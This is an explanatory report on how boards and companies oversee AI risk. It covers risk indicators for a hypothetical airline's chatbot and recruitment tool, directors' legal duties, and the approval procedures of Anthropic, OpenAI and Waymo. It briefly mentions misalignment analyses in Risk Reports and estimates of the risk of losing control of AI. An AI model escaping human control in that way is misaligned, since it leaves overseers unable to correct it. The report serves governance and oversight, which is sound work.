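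| Incidents by severity | Severe: death or serious injury. Moderate: a leak of personal data, or a main control that fails for over a day. Minor: all others | One moderate | One severe or three moderate | Chief operating officer | Tell the board's chair within 24 hours and investigate |
| Controls not tested | Main controls with no test of operating effectiveness in the past six months | One | Over 10% of them, or one on a high-tier system | Head of compliance | Test them within two weeks or restrict the system |
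| Overdue reviews | Systems past their review date | One | One that is over 30 days late | Chief information officer | Suspend the system until the review is complete |
| Exceptions granted | Current permissions to run a system without a control or check that company policy requires | Three | Five, or one past its end date | General counsel | End expired exceptions and grant no more |
| Dependence on one supplier | Estimated loss if the most widely used outside model failed in every system that relies on it | C$1 million | C$3 million | Head of purchasing | Arrange a substitute or a manual fallback |

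The next table shows two quarters of results for each indicator, what the indicator measures, and how its figure could improve while the risk stayed the same.

| Indicator | Last quarter | This quarter | What it measures | How it could improve without lowering risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems outside tolerance | 0 | 1 high-tier (red) | Risk | Someone loosens a limit |
| Customers out of pocket | 10, upper bound 17 | 12, upper bound 23 (amber) | Risk | Staff count only customers who complain |
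| Incidents by severity | None above minor | 1 moderate (amber) | Risk, but also how willing staff are to report | Staff report fewer incidents or rate them as less severe |
| Controls not tested | 7 of 48 | 3 of 48 (amber) | Strength of the evidence | Testers run the missing tests, or choose easy ones |
| Overdue reviews | 4 | 0 (green) | Activity | Reviewers finish the reviews, with or without care |
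| Exceptions granted | 2 | 2 (green) | Partly risk | The policy stops requiring the control |
| Dependence on one supplier | C$2 million | C$2 million (amber) | Risk | Staff assume that two suppliers use different models when both license the same one |

The number of overdue reviews is the only indicator that measures activity alone. Finishing four late reviews brings it to zero, but no system becomes safer until somebody acts on the findings. One of the reviews found that the recruitment tool's impact ratio was 0.67, below the limit of 0.8. The tool was probably just as biased a quarter earlier, when the report showed no systems outside tolerance. A director who saw only the new red result might think the airline had become riskier, when in fact it had learned about an existing risk.

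The estimated number of customers losing money rose from 10 to 12, but that could easily be chance. Last quarter's figure came from the test of 5,000 questions, and this quarter's comes from 2,600 live answers with six mistakes. The smaller sample pushed the upper bound of the estimate above 20. The airline should have people grade more answers before it spends money on a better filter.

The report should name every system outside tolerance, because a count or percentage can make a serious problem look small. The airline could truthfully tell its board that 94% of its medium- and high-tier systems are within tolerance, even though the one system outside tolerance ranks 12,000 job applicants. The risk team should leave out figures such as the share of staff who have completed AI training, because everyone could finish the course in the same month that the chatbot's error rate doubled.

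An exception appears on this page only if somebody records it. The flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers for contractors was in effect an exception, and the company didn't mention it in its February report. Walker and Fallon Smith, in an article for accountants, suggest asking when a system's measures last showed a problem and how the organisation found out. If managers can't remember one, the system may be very good, or the measures may be unable to detect problems.

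The chatbot answers about 12,500 refund questions between quarterly meetings, so a fault that began the day after one meeting could mislead many customers before the next. Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) surveyed over 200 directors of US public companies in autumn 2025, and 53% said they don't often receive real-time data between meetings. Directors don't need real-time data on refund answers, as long as managers act on red results at once and tell the board about the serious ones.

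### What boards receive

Most boards discuss AI, but far fewer seem to get figures about its risks. In Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), a survey of 772 directors and senior executives worldwide in late 2025, 26% said AI was on the agenda at every board meeting. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) from the National Association of Corporate Directors, a US membership body, more than 62% of about 200 people who serve public company boards said the full board set aside time to discuss AI. The two results are compatible because a board can set aside time for AI without discussing it at every meeting.

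Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026) reports that only 22% of public company directors in a September 2025 survey said their board had formal policies on AI governance or oversight. Another 60% said their board had discussed the subject or planned to. The survey was by Diligent, which sells software to boards.

Sneider (2026), in *The Board AI Briefing*, cites a 2025 finding by the consultancy McKinsey that only 15% of boards receive AI-related metrics. This figure is uncertain because it is second-hand and because "AI-related metrics" could mean cost savings as easily as error rates. Still, boards have a similar gap in cybersecurity, which they have overseen for much longer. In McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, one of the firm's partners says that fewer than 25% of boards look at cybersecurity metrics that relate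 to business impact.

NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026), which had 192 respondents, found gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need. Directors wanted more forward-looking reports. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all large companies now have board oversight of cybersecurity. Clearly defined oversight of AI is spreading quickly but is still less common.

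Most of these figures are self-reported, and none of the surveys checked what was in the board papers. Directors may not want to admit that they ignore a subject widely seen as important. Protiviti and McKinsey sell advice, Diligent sells software and NACD sells training, so all four benefit if boards feel unprepared.

The advice often favours indicators of activity over indicators of risk. Protiviti's *AI Oversight* suggests that boards track the share of AI uses deployed at scale, the share of major projects with a documented risk review, and management's confidence in responsible deployment. It also suggests tracking the frequency and severity of AI problems that reach the board, a much closer measure of risk. Management's confidence is a particularly poor indicator, because managers would be just as confident if a control had failed without anyone noticing.

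### Whether board attention reduces harm

Protiviti found that 63% of boards at companies with high returns from AI had AI on the agenda at every meeting, compared with 13% at companies with low returns. Respondents judged the returns themselves, and only 18%, about 140 people, reported high ones. Board attention may have improved the returns, but a company whose AI is making money also has more reason to discuss it.

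Neither Protiviti's survey nor the others examined whether AI systems harm fewer people at companies with attentive boards, and no published study appears to have done so. Such a study would be difficult because a board that asks good questions may uncover more incidents, so its company could look more dangerous than one whose board never asks. Researchers would need an independent count of harms, like the repeat measurements in the Gujarat pollution trial.

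Boeing's experience shows that regular board discussion of safety is not enough. Its board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off a Boeing aircraft in flight. Shareholders sued the directors, and the case is one of the best guides to what US law requires of a board's reports.

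### Directors' oversight duty in Delaware

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts strongly influence directors' duties. A shareholder who believes the directors have harmed the company can bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. A customer misled by a chatbot would have to sue separately.

The oversight duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of the company's central risks, particularly legal ones, and then pay attention to what it reports. They can breach the duty by having no such system, or by having one and consciously ignoring it. The shareholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing to do their job, and even gross negligence falls short of that.

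Directors can't protect themselves from legal claims by avoiding information. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Claims that directors ignored warnings can also proceed. Stradley Ronon (2026), a law firm, describes a January 2026 decision that let shareholders of eXp World Holdings pursue claims against directors over their response to allegations of sexual misconduct.

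The Boeing shareholders had a harder case because the board received so much information. Its safety committee received figures on debris left inside aircraft and on repairs to faulty work, along with the steps managers were taking in response. The aim of a separate procedure was to tell directors about serious incidents within 24 hours where practicable. The shareholders described such reports in 95 pages of their complaint and argued that nearly all of them were warnings the board had ignored.

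Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* in August. The judge held that a report of a general risk is not a "red flag" in the legal sense, and agreed with the defendants that the term would be meaningless if it covered everything. A red flag must be clear enough to show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious trouble, and it must resemble what later went wrong. Many of the Boeing reports concerned business risks, such as inexperienced workers and late parts, over which directors have wide discretion.

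The ruling gives boards a good reason to ask for detailed reports, since the reports helped the directors' defence. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026) add in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the ruling shows the value of clear routes for raising problems and of records of how the company followed them up. This advice is sensible, although their law firm represented Boeing and the directors.

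However, the ruling is about whether directors acted in good faith, so it doesn't show that the reports were good at preventing accidents. Zurn noted that much of the reporting had nothing to do with the causes of the blowout. Two yearly reports did mention compliance letters and notices that the aviation regulator had sent Boeing, but the shareholders did not allege that the directors knew exactly what these were about. That lack of detail helped the directors in court. To prevent accidents, a board needs to know what each notice is about as well as how many there are.

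If the airline were a Delaware company, its directors would have wide discretion over the chatbot's error rate, because that is mostly a business risk. But if the recruitment tool's bias breaks discrimination law and the directors see the same red result every quarter without responding, a shareholder could argue that they knowingly let the company break the law. The page should therefore mark any result that may involve a legal breach, and the minutes should record what the board decided to do about it.

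### Lawsuits over AI

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided a *Caremark* claim over a failure to oversee AI risk. In 2024, a Delaware judge dismissed a similar suit alleging that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent company from pooling customer data to train AI (Law360, 2024). Shareholders normally have to ask the board to sue before they can sue on the company's behalf, and the shareholder in this case had not shown that asking would be pointless.

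Shareholders have since brought two suits in federal courts over the use of copyrighted material to train AI. In April 2026, one sued 14 current and former directors and officers of the software company Adobe, alleging that they knowingly let the company train its models on pirated books, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability. In June, another sued 14 directors and officers of Microsoft, making similar allegations. According to the same blog, the Microsoft shareholder alleges that the board "received regular reports and approved the key decisions" on AI strategy.

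These are only allegations, and Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State rather than Delaware. But the complaint uses regular reports as evidence against the directors, while Boeing's reports helped its directors, because of what each board allegedly learned from them. Reports suggest good faith if they show that a company is trying to fix a risk, but bad faith if they show that it is knowingly breaking the law.

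### The UK declaration on controls

Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026. Under it, the board should declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. The board should also describe any that were not effective and what the company is doing about them. A company can depart from the provision if it explains why. Companies whose financial year ends in December will make their first declarations in early 2027.

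Each board decides which of its controls are material. The FRC's guidance lists controls over new technologies such as AI as one possibility. An airline might include the doctor's check on its in-flight medical tool and leave out the refund filter. Reviewing all the material controls could be a big change for many companies. Of the 100 companies sampled in the FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024*, 84 reported reviewing their controls, but only 27 had covered all the material ones.

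The declaration has some weaknesses as evidence about AI. PwC's *Provision 29*, based on the accounting firm's work with companies, reports that companies most commonly have 20 to 40 material controls and that the vast majority have grouped smaller controls together. If the airline declared its "AI governance framework" to be one control, the framework might still count as effective even though the phone app had bypassed the filter for six months. Companies are still deciding how many smaller controls can fail before the group counts as ineffective.

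PwC's questions for boards suggest that a company may not have to disclose a failure it has fully corrected by the year end. The airline might therefore not have to report a filter that was off from January to November but worked properly on 31 December. It should disclose a long failure anyway, because investors would otherwise see only that the filter was working at the year end.

Nobody outside the company has to test the controls. The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) explains that the external auditor reads the declaration and considers whether it conflicts with the accounts or anything learned during the audit. PwC found that most companies rely on a combination of statements from the people who run the controls, reviews by the staff who oversee them, and tests by internal auditors. Before approving the declaration, a director should ask which of these the company relies on for each AI control,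 because a statement from the person who runs the control is the weakest evidence of the three.

### What investors ask for

Shareholders can also vote against directors. Many large investors take voting advice from firms such as Glass Lewis. In its 2024 survey, 65% of US investors said companies should clearly disclose the board's role in overseeing AI, according to the Society for Corporate Governance (2026). Nearly half wanted that role written into a committee's charter or a similar document.

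Under a policy introduced for 2025, Glass Lewis generally makes no recommendation based on a company's oversight of AI until a material incident occurs, as Alliance Advisors explains. It may then recommend voting against the responsible directors if their oversight, response or disclosure was inadequate. This gives directors a reason to prepare for an incident, but investors who rely on the policy won't learn about weak oversight until something has gone wrong. The policy may become less important. From 2027, Glass Lewis will replace its single set of voting guidelines with policies that clients can tailor, according to Cooley's *Glass Lewis to Replace Benchmark Guidelines With Tailored Proxy Voting Policies* (2025).

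Another adviser, ISS, has added AI to its governance scores for companies. *New AI & Vesting Factors in ISS Governance QualityScore* (2025) lists the new questions, which include whether the board oversees AI and how many directors have AI skills. Investors can answer these from public documents, which makes companies easy to compare. But the airline could improve its answers by changing a committee's charter and appointing a director with a computing background, without changing which applicants the recruitment tool rejects.

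## Who approves the remaining risk, and how

The refund chatbot's approval expires on 1 October. In September, the head of customer service asks to renew it for a year, and somebody has to decide whether the airline will accept the remaining risk.

The board can't decide on all 40 of the airline's AI systems itself, so it gives named managers and committees the power to decide within set limits, which is called delegated authority. A system's tier in the inventory already determines who approves it if it meets its acceptance criterion. The airline also has to specify who decides whether to accept a system that doesn't meet its criterion, or the decision will probably go to whoever most wants to launch it.

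| Remaining risk | Low tier | Medium tier | High tier | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the whole criterion | Head of department | Executive in charge of the service | Executive risk committee | One year |
| Best estimate within every limit, but the evidence falls short | Executive in charge of the service | Executive risk committee | Board's risk committee | 60 days |
| Best estimate over a limit | Executive risk committee | Board's risk committee | Full board | 30 days, with a plan to get back under the limit |
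| Probable breach of the law, or too many deaths or injuries | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | None |

In the third row, the system stays restricted or switched off until the decision.

An executive in charge of a service often has a launch target to meet, so the airline adds a rule that a written objection from the chief risk officer moves any decision up one level. The chief risk officer can't block a launch this way, but the executive can't ignore the objection either.

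Because risks add up across systems, the board should also set a total limit for each executive.

### From proposal to signature

The committee needs the papers about a week before it meets. The papers should include the request, the one-page summary of the assurance case, the latest risk estimate with its range, the results of the control tests, and the cost of each alternative. Reviewers should send their objections directly to the committee, because a manager who wants approval may soften them in a summary.

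For the chatbot, graders found six mistakes in 2,600 live answers. The best estimate is 2.3 wrong answers per 1,000, which is within the limit of 4, but the 95% upper bound is 4.6. The criterion also requires at least 5,000 real questions. The evidence does not meet it, so the decision goes to the executive risk committee, which has four choices.

The board could approve the chatbot for a year, but that would ignore the criterion. If it sent the proposal back for more evidence or refused it, the existing approval would lapse on 1 October and call-centre staff would take over. They get 5 refund questions per 1,000 wrong, so customers would probably be worse off.

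The last choice is a short approval with conditions. The chatbot will answer about 4,200 refund questions in October. At the best estimate, about ten answers will be wrong and one customer will lose money. At the upper bound, the figures are about 19 and two, still slightly better than the call centre. Meanwhile, graders can check another 2,400 answers from the logs, which takes about 80 hours. The committee chooses this option and agrees in advance what will follow from the result:

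- With 12 mistakes or fewer in the full 5,000, the executive in charge may approve the chatbot for a year.
- With 13 to 19, the proposal comes back to the committee.
- With 20 or more, the chatbot stops answering refund questions that day.

If the true rate is 2.3 per 1,000, the chatbot has about a two-in-three chance of the first result. The acceptance record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
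|---|---|
| Decision | Approve with conditions, 1 to 31 October |
| System | Refund chatbot on the website and phone app, current model version; published refund rules only |
| Remaining risk | 2.3 wrong answers per 1,000; about one customer out of pocket in October |
| Strength of the evidence | Moderate: six mistakes in 2,600 answers; upper bound of 4.6 is over the limit |
| Who bears the risk | Customers, especially bereaved travellers; the airline repays them within 30 days |
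| Alternative | Call-centre staff, who get 5 per 1,000 wrong |
| Conditions | Head of customer service: grade 2,400 more answers by 15 October. Chatbot team: hold unusual answers overnight until a reviewer has read them |
| Ends early if | The supplier changes the model, the stored policy differs from the website, or graders find a 20th mistake |
| Objection | The head of compliance wanted no refund answers after 9 p.m.; the committee thought that holding the unusual ones was enough |
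| Signed | Chief operating officer, by name, for the committee, 24 September |
| After 31 October | Refund answers stop unless somebody signs a new record |

The last row matters because people forget about conditions once a system is running. If the chatbot kept running by default, late grading could go unnoticed. Short approvals can also become permanent, since twelve one-month renewals add up to a year of operation on weak evidence. The airline should send any request for a second extension to the next level up for approval.

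The recruitment tool's bias is over the limit and may break discrimination law, a risk that nobody at the airline has the authority to accept. The committee therefore refuses to renew the approval, and recruiters go back to reading every application until the supplier can show that it has fixed the tool.

### Anthropic's procedure

Three companies have published enough about their own approvals to compare.

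| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | A report every three to six months on many models | One deployment | One software release, in stated places |
| Who assesses the risk | Staff experts | Staff, then a Safety Advisory Group | The owner of each test method, then a steering committee |
| Who accepts it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or somebody the chief executive chooses | The Safety Board |
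| Role of the directors | Learn of the decision afterwards, except in one case | Can review, delay or reverse it | The guidelines give them none |

Anthropic's procedure is in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it still listed as current on 2 December 2026. Staff experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The report and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it. They have a lot to read, since the misalignment section of the August report runs to more than 60 pages.

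The chief executive and the officer then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the Trust have to approve the decision only if marginal risk plays a major role in it. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role is major. If the chief executive and the officer do, they decide whether they need anyone else's permission. Leaving that judgement to the Trust would be safer.

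In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer. But the reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the officer have already decided. Anthropic is trying to have the review finished before the board sees the report, and may later require this.

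Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a much riskier model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days from recognising the risk to publish the analysis. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must then explain how it decided to use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This is a useful check on the company's judgement, but it comes too late to prevent any harm the model has already done.

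Anthropic also plans to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Its own first review, in 2024, found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that this and a few other lapses had posed minimal risk. The new policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. That is a fair reason, but since Anthropic can change its own deadlines, its board, which must approve changes to the policy, needs to ask why they are being changed.

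### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates the people who assess a risk from the person who accepts it. Staff write one report on what a model can do and, if it is capable enough to be dangerous, a second on the safeguards. The second report covers the ways severe harm could happen, which safeguards address each one, how well they work, what risk remains and what is still uncertain. The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

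The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. These options don't include refusing release outright, and the group has to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive's side appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and can also decide without the group. A member who objects to a popular launch therefore depends for reappointment on the person who wants to launch.

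The Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), managers brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee and the full board can delay a release until the company deals with their concerns, and the board can also reverse a decision.

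Сизов (2026) goes further in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a news report that draws on TechCrunch, and describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra. The difference matters if the committee is slow or badly informed. A release that needed the committee's signature could not go ahead until it signed, but under the Preparedness Framework a release can go ahead unless the directors step in.

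OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, added requirements for the record. For each model it covers, OpenAI must write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would make that reasoning fail. It must also update its report on a model in the EU if something seriously undermines the case for accepting the risk, and consider at least every six months whether its most capable models need an update. These are good rules, and the airline's record includes the one about foreseeable changes. The framework also makes the directors of OpenAI's Irish company responsible for overseeing the risks in the EU, but doesn't change who makes the final decision on releases.

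In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known critic, to the committee. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and now advises a US government body that evaluates AI models. He has to stay out of that body's model evaluations and all its dealings with OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, still chairs the committee.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano gave subjective estimates of that risk of 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. A committee member who believes this could still approve a particular model, because the estimates are about where the industry is heading and most of the danger would come from later, more capable systems.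 But if the committee considers only one release at a time, it could approve every step towards a result that this member considers unacceptable. The committee should therefore also ask for an estimate of the risk from the company's plans for the next year.

### Waymo's procedure

Waymo runs driverless taxis, so it has to decide whether each new version of its software is safe enough for public roads. Waymo (2025) noted that the industry had no agreed way to do this. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's method, which has twelve criteria.

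Six of them are about driving. Waymo predicts how many collisions the software will have per million miles, by severity, and compares the result with human drivers. It also tests how well the software avoids crashes that other road users start, and compares its performance with a reference, such as a model of a sober, attentive driver. The other four cover traffic rules, cars that stop where they shouldn't, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries. The remaining six cover the analysis of possible faults, cybersecurity, whether the system meets its technical requirements, software bugs, the handling of known risks, and monitoring on the road.

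Each test method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on how the new software did. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides. It also approves the targets before each round of evaluation.

Besides approving or rejecting a release, the Safety Board decides which conditions the cars may drive in, how quickly the software spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide those miles between cities. For example, it could exclude driving in thick fog from the first release.

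A cap on miles is especially useful when the evidence is thin. Suppose tests put the rate of serious crashes at 0.1 per million miles but can't rule out 0.5. At the higher rate, the fleet would have about ten serious crashes in 20 million miles. A cap of 1 million miles would reduce the expected number to 0.5 and let Waymo learn more before raising the cap.

The Safety Board weighs all twelve criteria together, so failing one does not automatically stop a release. This leaves room for judgement, but the board could also use it to excuse a failure. Waymo partly guards against this by having safety experts who did not design the approval process write the case for it, and having another internal reviewer check their work for bias. But everyone involved works for Waymo, and the paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are.

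Of the three procedures, Waymo's is the best model for most companies. Waymo sets targets first, decides on one release at a time and treats the scale of the release as part of the decision. The airline could similarly cap the number of questions its chatbot answers. AI developers would find Waymo's criteria harder to copy, because Waymo can compare its cars' crash record with that of human drivers, and nobody has a similar record of catastrophes caused by AI models.

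### How often anybody refuses

Few refusals are public. Favarò and colleagues mention in a footnote that single events have blocked an entire deployment at Waymo and restricted one already running, but they don't describe the events.

OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. In July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay to a model that anyone could download, to allow more safety tests. OpenAI released the model the following month. OpenAI did not say in either case that directors had insisted on the delay. There appears to be no public case of the Safety and Security Committee using its power to delay a release.

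The most important and most recent case is Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up. This is strong evidence that a leading developer will hold models back at a real commercial cost. It is much weaker evidence about the approval procedure, because the chief executive can pause releases even if neither the board nor the Trust has objected. A pause in general release also needn't stop the company's own staff from using the models, and some of the risks Anthropic worries about most come from that use.

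A lack of public refusals doesn't prove that the committees approve everything. Staff may drop a weak proposal before it reaches a committee, and a company has little reason to announce that it nearly released something dangerous. Even a committee that has approved every proposal so far may be willing to refuse one. A committee that refuses one proposal in eight, on average, would still approve 20 in a row about 7% of the time.

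Companies could settle much of this by publishing how many proposals they approve, approve with conditions, send back and refuse each year. These totals wouldn't reveal secrets about the models. The airline's board should ask for the same figures, and for the number of conditions that staff met on time.

### What the people who approve don't know

Approvers and directors depend on staff for nearly everything they know about a model. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports make the company more transparent but point out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

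Sometimes managers know about a problem and don't tell the board. *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes an example. In late 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of GPT-4. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three changes to the model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee told one of them after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned the test.

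Microsoft told The New York Times in 2024 that the joint board had approved the test later. Late approval could still have led to changes, but it couldn't protect people who had already used the model. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said the same year that an outside review had found that product safety was not why the directors dismissed Altman in 2023. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint that they had received wrong information about approvals. Toner discovered the error by asking for a document, which any director can do.

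In other cases, managers don't know about the problem either. When Anthropic approved its February 2026 report, its managers didn't know about the gap in the company's classifiers, so more honesty with the board would not have helped.

Independent tests of the controls can uncover what managers don't know. A board can learn what managers haven't passed on by meeting the assessors without their managers present. It should ask them what they wanted to test but couldn't, and whether the paper leaves out anything they wrote. OpenAI's committee has regular contact with the safety and security teams, which makes such meetings easier to arrange.

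### Commercial pressure

The cost of a delay usually appears in somebody's budget, but the harm it prevents often doesn't. The airline's recruitment tool saves C$400,000 a year, so each month without it costs the recruitment department about C$33,000. Because the tool is biased, about four women a month miss out on a place they should have had, but no department has to account for that. The person who proposes a launch should have to present both figures together.

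The pressure on AI developers is much greater. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, and delaying a model can reduce the revenue investors look at. Shareholders would also lose from a disaster, so they have some reason to accept a delay, but the lost revenue is certain and immediate, while the disaster may never happen.

During these preparations, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's directors can settle the dispute more easily than outsiders can. They should ask who now writes the reports that the Safety Advisory Group reads, how many people do that work, and whether that number has fallen while the models have become more capable.

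### Safety staff who leave

Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives also left in July. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to draw attention to AI development that Coxon considered irresponsible.

Resignations are hard to interpret. People leave for better pay, because they are tired or because they have lost an argument, and several of OpenAI's former staff have moved to Anthropic. But when someone gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning, that is a reason to take them seriously, even if the warning is wrong. Anthropic's pause came less than three months after Coxon resigned and partly addresses the criticism, but the resignation may not have caused it.

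Dismissals may worry the remaining staff. In October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety and alignment. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They argued that staff can't tell what is allowed if behaviour that was normal one month can get them fired the next. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press.

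Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. If people in such jobs become afraid to disagree, the committee's papers will contain fewer objections, and a director could easily mistake that for a sign that the model is safer. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and a company has to be able to dismiss staff who break its rules. But the committee should look into the dismissals itself, because the managers who carried them out can't judge them impartially.

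Both companies have written protections for staff who speak up. Any OpenAI employee can report a possible breach of the Preparedness Framework, and can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and gives its board a summary every quarter. Staff can take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a director. Anthropic must also share the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who might notice mistakes. It may not use contracts to stop former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

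These rules help only if people trust them, which a board can't learn from reading the policy. An independent director should interview every senior member of the safety staff who leaves, whatever the reason, and ask which approvals they disagreed with. The director can then compare the answers with the acceptance records. If someone objected to a release but its record lists no objections, the board should find out who left the objection out.
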